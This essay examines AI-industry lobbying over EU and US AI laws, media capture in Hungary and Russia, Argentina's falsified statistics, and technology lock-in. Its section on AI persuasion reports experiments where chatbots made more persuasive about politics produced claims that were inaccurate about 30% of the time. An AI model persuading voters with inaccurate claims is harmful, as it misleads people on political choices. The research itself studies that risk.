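The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed duties for their developers in June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions, and Microsoft asked them to remove references to independent experts.

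Negotiations stalled on November 10, 2023, because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for these models. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes their position to pressure from two developers, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. Mistral was only months old, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and had called for more regulation while in that post. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November.

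The deal reached that December dropped most of the duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency rules, but the stricter safety duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable".

The companies clearly intended to weaken the rules, and they had the access to do it. It is harder to show that they changed the governments' minds, because France and Germany wanted their own AI industries and might have taken the same position anyway. The best evidence that they did comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French startup Dust, who dined with President Macron and wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard Macron make an announcement based on it the next.

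Industry did not get everything it wanted. The three governments had proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules, but the final Act binds developers whom the Commission's original proposal did not regulate. The training threshold also covers more developers than it once did. Corporate Europe Observatory said in early 2024 that only GPT-4 met it, but the leading models of every large developer now do.

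### The code of practice and the digital omnibus

The AI Act left the details of the duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives developers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that two campaign groups accused big technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the text, and that the US government also wrote to the Commission opposing it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

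Meta attacked the second draft of the code as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft then moved away from outside evaluation as the default, a change that WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* criticizes. The final version of July 2025 requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models but allows exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The law guaranteed the companies influence over the code, and the timing suggests they used it. But the code commits its signatories to more than they had to do before, so this is weak capture at most.

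In July 2025 more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that November, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

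The companies got much of the delay they had asked for, but late technical standards were another reason for it. The EU had asked two standards bodies to write standards that companies could follow, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected some companies of deliberately slowing standards bodies down. If that happened here, the missing standards would also be a sign of industry influence, but one interviewee's suspicion doesn't establish it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is disappointed for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act overregulates and that the omnibus merely bought time.

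### California and New York

A California law on training data is the best-documented case of companies weakening an AI rule. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the bill's amendments. Legislators first wanted developers to publish "a description" of their training data, but later settled for "a high-level summary". After further objections from lobbyists, they allowed general ranges instead of precise figures, added exceptions and limited the law to generative AI. The final text has no enforcement provisions. The case meets the capture test fairly well, because the bill was meant to protect consumers through transparency and each round of lobbying moved the text further from that purpose. Some objections may still have been sound, such as the complaint that the original definition of AI was too broad.

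SB 1047 drew far more attention in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to sue before a catastrophe. They made both changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

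Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, even though a smaller model used in a power grid or a hospital might be more dangerous. AI companies had lobbied for a veto, but someone with no stake in the outcome could have raised the same objection, and prominent academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Anthropic's influence on the amendments is therefore better established than those companies' influence on the veto.

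A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, inspired in part by a panel of academics he had appointed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It doesn't require outside audits. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of the companies' public positions, calls both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act too weak to make much difference, but notes that trusted experts were more hopeful.

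New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and bring the text close to California's. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and added an office to oversee developers.

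The industry lobbied hard against the RAISE Act, and most of the changes to the bill favored the industry, so the lobbying probably had some influence. But companies had long complained about conflicting state rules, and copying California's rules was a reasonable response.

### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed it. So did many Republican governors and state attorneys general, who did not want to lose their states' laws on child safety and fake images. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried that autumn to put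 a moratorium in the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and directed officials to identify burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on whether states give in to the threat. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado's law as the test case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers EPIC, which has contested every federal move against state AI laws since the order.

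In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, leading developers would have to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. By late October Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

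The moratorium failed, so it cannot count as capture, even though companies wanted it. The executive order comes closer, because Trump gave companies some of the relief from state laws that they had asked for, five months after the Senate's vote. But he also presented AI as a contest with China that America had to win, so he may not have needed persuading.

### The American and British institutes

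Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and gained a team on criminal misuse. That June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Resisting such regulation could conflict with its job of testing American companies' products.

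Neither change meets the capture test on the public record. Both fit the priorities of the governments that made them, and no published document shows that companies asked for them. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had urged Congress to make the US institute permanent. That request was compatible with the developers' self-interest, since a voluntary testing body gives them free expertise and cannot stop them from releasing a model. The institutes still did useful work under their new names. In 2025 both helped find security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI fixed them.

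The institutes' lack of legal power is a bigger weakness than their new names, because both rely on companies to give them access. Britain had promised a law on the most powerful models but then postponed it. Birhane and colleagues list this delay among the ways governments weaken oversight.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

American law lets political committees known as super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who oppose AI regulation that the network considers excessive. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

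*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a state legislator and was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future had named him as its first target a month before Hochul signed the act. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. It is unclear whether the spending defeated him, because some of it supported him, and because the winner, Micah Lasher, had the backing of the district's retiring congressman. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

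The AI industry did badly in the November 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centres helped some of them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs supported also lost.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency committees had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Across the twelve races, the committees had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. Most of this was probably cryptocurrency money. A week before the election, Sledge had found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that Leading the Future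 had spent $7.4 million on the general election.

These results count against the idea that the industry can choose its regulators, but they don't rule out influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the committees also supported many candidates who were certain to win. Those members may be more willing to take a donor's call. A state legislator who saw millions spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. Nobody has measured how often that happens, and it would leave no vote or amendment to study.

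### The companies' reasons

One of the two main reasons companies give for opposing state laws is that following fifty different sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small firms. This concern has some merit, since state legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025 alone. But it is an argument for a single national rule, and the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without providing one. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* finds that companies supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal framework, which suggests they wanted fewer rules as well as more consistent ones.

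AI companies also argue that regulation would slow American companies down while China catches up. That is plausible for a law that holds back new models for months, but much less so for SB 53, which requires reports that cost little compared with training a leading model. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the rule, but the experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies regularly used it against regulation in general.

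### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Some critics have the opposite worry, that AI companies might welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors, as Stigler expected. If a rule costs every firm $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 20%. Licensing could have this effect. OpenAI's chief executive suggested a licensing agency for powerful models to the Senate in May 2023, but Congress did not create one.

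*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI will turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and that these companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would also attract professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and doctors, who might use it to protect their jobs. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

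The laws passed so far give limited support to the worry that companies use AI policy against competitors. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it leaves small rivals mostly alone. It did turn practices that Anthropic already followed into obligations for Anthropic's large competitors, but the cost to them is small, and an overlap of interests doesn't prove intent. The worry came up in only three of the interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, and in one of them the expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Industries can also warn of regulatory capture as a lobbying tactic to avoid regulation, which *Reverse regulatory capture* names in its title.

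### Which outcomes would be hard to reverse

Most of the industry's victories since 2023 are ordinary political outcomes that a later government could undo.

| Outcome | What it would take to reverse it | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto | A new bill, as with SB 53 | Small, since legislators could try again |
| Weaker RAISE Act | An ordinary New York law | Less pressure on developers to comply |
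| EU delay | Nothing, unless legislators delay again | A gap in oversight until 2027 or 2028 |
| New remits for the institutes | A decision by the government | Less official testing in the dropped areas |
| Narrower disclosure rules | An ordinary law or a revised code | Harms become harder to notice |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | An act of Congress or a fixed end date | States can notice harms but not act on them |

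Weak disclosure rules can be more damaging than low fines. A legislature can raise fines if it finds that companies are ignoring the law, but it has no reason to revisit the law if it never receives that evidence. SB 53 may therefore be more useful for correcting weak regulation than its modest penalties would imply, because incident reports and protected whistleblowers could provide evidence that a stricter law is needed.

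A federal ban on state AI laws would reduce the ability to correct harms most directly. California and New York acted while Congress did nothing, and a ban would prevent states from doing so. Repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. As an illustration, suppose that Congress has a 10% chance each year of passing adequate rules, and that states would act as soon as a ban ended. A harm discovered at the start of a ten-year ban would go unregulated for about 6.5 years on average, and for the full ten years in 35% of cases. Under a three-year ban, the average would be about 2.7 years.

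A federal ban on state AI laws could also correct mistakes, since a bad law in a large state can affect companies and customers everywhere, including people who can't vote in that state. But Congress can already override a particular state law with a better national one. A general ban would also block laws that states later find they need.

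## Damage to public information

Damage to public information can keep people from noticing a harm at all, whereas a ban on state AI laws would stop states from acting on harms that people already know about. If nobody notices a harm, no court hears a case about it and no voter holds it against the government, however well the courts and elections work.

Suppose people take an average of 1 year to notice a certain kind of harm, and institutions then take an average of 2 years to end it. The harm lasts 3 years on average. If people take 10 years to notice it instead, it lasts 12 years, and making the courts and parliament twice as fast would only reduce that to 11.

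A government can make harms harder to notice by gaining control over the owners of news outlets, falsifying or suppressing statistics, or flooding the public with false material. Reporting can also shrink when the income that paid for it disappears, even if no one attacks it.

### Hungary's captured media

*The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) explains that scholars borrowed the term "media capture" from the study of regulation to describe forms of control subtler than censorship or state ownership. Hungary under Fidesz is the standard European case. In 2018 pro-government businesspeople donated dozens of outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, whose creation the government exempted from competition review. KESMA owned every regional newspaper in the country. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* reports that KESMA came to hold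 more than 470 outlets and that more than 1,000 journalists lost their jobs as Fidesz remade the media after 2010.

State advertising paid for much of this. A government office gave one agency the exclusive right to place state advertising for years at a time, as the media scholar Gábor Polyák describes in IntelliNews' *After Orbán, can Hungary reclaim its media?*. Outlets assured of this money could offer private advertisers artificially low prices, which also took revenue from independent outlets.

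A state lottery might advertise in a government-friendly newspaper because lottery customers read it. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), Szeidl and Szucs ruled out such market explanations by examining sudden changes in outlets' political connections. The following figures come from their 2017 working paper on the same data.

In 2011 the business group of Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former roommate, bought the free newspaper *Metropol*. Within a month state-owned firms raised its share of their print advertising from 20% to 50%, while private firms hardly changed theirs. In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out in public, and the share of state advertising going to Simicska's two daily papers dropped from 60% to 20%. His main paper, *Magyar Nemzet*, then began to write about corruption and soon gave the subject about 70% more space than a right-wing daily that the quarrel had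 not affected. The reverse happened at the news site Origo after a firm with ties to Orbán's circle bought it in 2016. Its state advertising rose sharply, and its share of articles about corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to that of its main rival.

Owners who admire a government may praise it without being paid. The 2021 article tries to separate the effect of owners' convictions from that of government money and concludes that both mattered. It also finds that state advertising attracts sympathetic investors because it makes owning a newspaper more profitable for them. Cutting off government money should therefore weaken this kind of capture considerably but not end it.

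### What one independent channel can do

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election helps measure what voters lose when independent news disappears. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places with and without its signal. Whether a place received NTV was largely a matter of chance once they accounted for differences such as income and city size.

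Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The effect may be unusually large because the government's party was only a few months old and few voters were loyal to it. NTV's owner favoured the opposition, so the study measures the effect of hearing a rival account, not a neutral one.

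In April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the television channel NTV. A government has a strong reason to silence a channel that can reduce its vote by nine points, which is how damage to public information can become entrenched.

### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government began to falsify its inflation rate in early 2007. Officials had pressed the national statistics institute, INDEC, for the confidential names of the shops where it collected prices and then replaced the director of the price index. Official inflation stayed near or below 10% a year while prices rose about twice as fast or more. This saved the state money because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index. If prices rise 20% a year and the index only 8%, a payment linked to the index loses about a third of its value in four years (1.08⁴/1.20⁴ ≈ 0.66).

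Because prices are public, outsiders could detect that Argentina's official inflation figures were too low. The economist Alberto Cavallo had a program copy prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he reports that inflation calculated from these prices roughly matched the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but was nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. A fault in the program would presumably have shown up in the other four countries too.

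The government also attacked the alternative figures, and in 2011 it fined private economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom the law protected, then announced the average of those estimates every month. In 2013 Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund had ever censured, but the falsification really ended only after voters elected Mauricio Macri president in 2015. INDEC stopped publishing the index while it rebuilt its methods, and resumed in June 2016. The IMF lifted the censure that November.

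Few Argentines seem to have believed the official figures in the meantime, since people who buy food every week have their own evidence about prices. Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016) that households took the official rate into account but mentally corrected it upwards.

Researchers have much less evidence about Argentina's national poverty rate. INDEC, the national statistics institute, put it at 4.7% in early 2013 and then stopped publishing it. The rebuilt institute's first figure, in 2016, was 32.2%. Some of the difference reflects new methods and a sharp devaluation, and nobody can now survey households for the missing years. Suppressing statistics can therefore do more lasting damage than faking them, at least where no outsider is collecting the same data.

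### Flooding and AI persuasion

False material can draw attention away from other things even if nobody believes it. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Using leaked emails from one district's propaganda office, they found that the comment writers posted praise and patriotic slogans, often when protest seemed likely, and mostly avoided arguing with critics.

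Language models make such material cheaper, and they can also hold conversations. Several large experiments have measured how far these conversations change political views.

| Experiment | Design | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (2025), United States | About 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump before the 2024 election | Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, Harris supporters 1.5 points towards Trump |
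| Lin and colleagues (2025), Canada and Poland | The same design before the 2025 elections | About 10 points among opposing voters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), Britain | 76,977 people, 19 models, 707 political issues | About 16 points for the most persuasive set-up |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), United States | 10,417 people, chatbots compared with real campaign advertisements | About equally persuasive once people were exposed |

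The American shift towards Harris was about four times the effect earlier studies found for campaign advertisements, which is usually tiny. The British experiment is more worrying for public information. Training and instructing models to persuade made them more effective, mainly because they made more factual claims in each conversation, but they became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

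All of these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, but a campaign would first have to find voters willing to do so. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up. The difficulty of finding willing voters may lessen as people start asking chatbots about politics unprompted. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026.

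Fakes may also help politicians deny what is true, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Calling the story fake won back more support than apologizing or staying silent. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower trust in the media generally. The experiments ran before convincing fake video became easy to make, so politicians may now find real video easier to deny.

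### Chatbots' answers to voters

Chatbots can misinform voters without anyone intending it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the November 2026 midterms. The test covered 63 races and collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions. NPR reported the October results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

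Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, reports that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got similar results on the public website.

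These are error rates for answers, and nobody has counted how many voters acted on a wrong one. Election offices still publish the right dates, so this kind of error is easy to correct. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a problem that is harder to repair. The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county, and the mistakes often came from websites that themselves seemed to be AI-made. This is early evidence for the loop of AI-polluted information that Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesized, at least for local elections, where few reporters publish more reliable information.

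### Predictions of AI election manipulation

Despite these experiments, there is little sign that AI has swung an election. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor list election manipulation among the risks that many people thought were imminent but that "have not materialized". They had examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They argue that people who share false stories usually want to believe them already, so the spread of these stories is limited by the number of willing believers rather than the supply of fakes.

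Hungary's 2026 campaign supports part of this argument. In the summer of 2025, a company run by a Fidesz ally became the European Union's largest buyer of political advertising on YouTube. Its AI-made videos attacking Magyar were shown an estimated 650 million times on YouTube and Facebook, in a country of 9.6 million people. One deepfake from the campaign showed Ukrainian forces executing a Hungarian soldier. Despite this large-scale manipulation, Fidesz lost the election by almost 15 points.

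However, election results are a poor way to detect small effects. If AI moved one voter in a hundred, the shift would go unnoticed in a landslide but could decide a close race. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The chatbot experiments don't settle this, because they mostly compared chatbots with advertisements or written messages and asked about ordinary political choices.

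AI can help refute false claims as well as produce them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written warnings about election myths on 5,432 registered voters around the 2024 election, presenting the warnings as articles and as conversations.

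Journalists use AI to find things that no newsroom has the staff to look for. *The New York Times* trained an image-recognition program to search satellite pictures of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, and reporters checked what it found. The British charity Full Fact built software that scans broadcasts and websites for claims its staff have already checked. Reporters and fact-checkers can find more with such tools, provided that somebody still employs them.

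### Lost income for reporting

*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), by Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after American local newspapers closed, apparently because lenders expected worse management without press scrutiny. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) found that companies' local facilities broke slightly more rules after such closures and incurred penalties about 15% higher. These effects are modest, but they include only violations that were detected and risks that lenders priced in, so the full harm may be larger.

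AI summaries in search results threaten the income of the remaining newspapers, because readers who get their answer from the summary may not visit the site that reported it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that showed one. The study was observational, so the difference may partly be because the kinds of question that produce a summary lead to fewer clicks anyway.

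The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in January 2026 that Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI summaries probably don't account for the whole decline. Only 18% of the searches in Pew's data produced a summary, so even if summaries caused the entire difference in clicks between searches with and without them, they would have reduced total clicks by about 8%. Summaries have since become more common, but news sites were already losing readers to video and social media before summaries appeared.

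The loss of reporting reinforces itself to some extent. With fewer reporters, AI systems have fewer reliable pages to cite, and machine-written pages fill the gap. But this doesn't stop legislatures from subsidizing local news or making AI companies pay for it, or readers from donating. The process resembles path dependence more than self-entrenchment, as long as enough reporting survives for people to know what they have lost.

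### Fidesz's defeat as a test

Fidesz lost Hungary's 2026 election despite its control of the media, so such control is not always enough to entrench a government. The Fidesz government controlled over 80% of the media, according to Judit Szakács's chapter on Hungary for the Reuters Institute (2026). Between February and December 2025, opposition politicians got less than 5% of the airtime on public television's main news bulletin, and its coverage of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, was mostly negative.

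The remaining independent outlets mattered out of proportion to their number. If each of ten independent outlets has a 30% chance of uncovering a particular scandal, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If a government captures eight, the chance is still 51%, but capturing the last two brings it to zero. Magyar became known through a single interview on the independent YouTube channel Partizán in February 2024. When Fidesz introduced a bill in 2025 that could have let the government fine or ban organizations with foreign funding, their supporters made record donations. Partizán and the news site Telex received more than any other civic group under a scheme that lets taxpayers assign 1% of their income tax, and Fidesz suspended the bill.

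Magyar also reached voters directly, by visiting more than 700 towns and villages. In *The 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections*, Priebus (2026) considers these visits crucial in rural areas where government-controlled outlets were often the only ones people had. Like Argentina's shoppers, Hungarians could also see some problems for themselves, including stagnant living standards and the state of their hospitals.

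All the same, Fidesz had won three elections in a row since it began to remake the media. How much the media changes contributed is uncertain. In 2022 Fidesz led the united opposition by about 20 points. An effect as large as NTV's in Russia would have narrowed that lead by some 15 points, not enough to change the winner. Hungarian voters also had firmer party loyalties than Russians in 1999, so the true effect was probably smaller. The media changes may have mattered more over time, by discouraging challengers and keeping scandals small.

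Some harms stayed hidden until the government fell. The public learned only after the election that, a month before the vote, the defence ministry had signed a contract worth more than 1.3 trillion forints (about €3.7 billion) with a favoured telecommunications company.

Fidesz's media system collapsed within weeks of the party losing office (Reuters, 2026, *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat*). The largest commercial channel dismissed its news director and dropped its main bulletin. The news site Index removed its editor after admitting that the tax plan it had published during the campaign as a secret plan of Magyar's party was not the party's. *Wie Orbáns Medien jetzt umgebaut werden* (Oberbucher, 2026) reports that public television suspended its news and apologized for its lies. These outlets had depended on state money and on their owners' expectation that Fidesz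 would keep winning, so, unlike a court whose judges serve twelve-year terms, they could not outlast the party's time in office.

The Hungarian evidence therefore suggests that damage to public information slows correction but does not permanently prevent it. The damage perpetuates itself when a government can also close the last independent outlets or ignore the vote. Fidesz did neither, but Russia's government took over NTV and then silenced most of its other critics, and Venezuela's disregarded an election result that the opposition had documented in detail.

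Rebuilding public information takes longer than removing propaganda. Only 17% of Hungarians say they trust the news, the lowest share among the 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's survey, although they trust independent outlets more than those Fidesz controlled. *Hungary 2026* (2026), CMPF's assessment of media pluralism, found that independent local reporting barely exists. Polyák told Reuters that some regional papers might close without state advertising, which would leave their readers without a local paper.

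The new government has also kept some influence for itself. A law passed in June lets government and opposition nominate equal numbers of members to the bodies that supervise public media. Priebus reports that media experts still consider political influence substantial and complain that nobody consulted them. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) reports that by November the reform had written independence into law but had also centralized control and included plans to cut up to 160 jobs.

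## Dependence on harmful technologies

Dependence lock-in is the continued use of a harmful technology because people, firms or the state have come to rely on it. It can keep a harm going even when the press reports the harm accurately. It has four main sources. Owners have sunk money into equipment that works only with the technology. Alternatives have disappeared, along with the skills to use them. Workers, shareholders and governments depend on the income the technology brings. Some users, including many smokers, cannot stop.

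### Collingridge's dilemma and carbon lock-in

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a society can change it cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Early caution does not easily resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because it can mean replacing many technologies that would have proved harmless. Suppose one new technology in twenty turns out to be harmful, and any harm becomes known only after fifteen years. Replacing a technology costs 10 in its first year and 150 after fifteen years. Replacing all twenty at the start costs 200. Waiting and replacing only the harmful one costs 150 plus fifteen years of harm, so early action is worthwhile only if that harm exceeds 50. Collingridge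 distrusted forecasts and recommended choosing technologies for which mistakes are cheap to discover and undo.

Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) explains why economies keep burning fossil fuels despite the known harm to the climate. Power stations and roads last for decades, and institutions form around them. In the United States, taxes on petrol pay for roads, new roads encourage driving, and more driving brings in more tax. Universities train engineers for the existing system, and unions and trade associations defend it.

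Countries can still end their dependence on a harmful technology. Coal generated about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after September 2024. Gas and wind power had become affordable, a carbon price made coal expensive, and few British coal miners remained to oppose the change.

### Early warnings about leaded petrol

In December 1921, engineers at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. Treating a gallon of petrol cost about a penny. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the engineers, expected the additive to earn $36 million a year from a fifth of the market. When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered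 the matter seriously but had no experimental data.

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within about a week after making the lead additive for petrol. Some had hallucinated and become violent. Other workers had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

In a speech in April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop very gradually, and that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). His warning described Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. Henderson also expected 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors to miss the poisoning in patients who had inhaled the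 lead.

In May 1925, GM and Standard Oil, which sold the lead additive through their joint company Ethyl, told a federal conference that no substitute existed. They knew this was false. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking, and the Commerce Department had just reported that two dozen other countries used alcohol blends. Drivers came to depend on lead only later, as refiners and carmakers designed their products around it.

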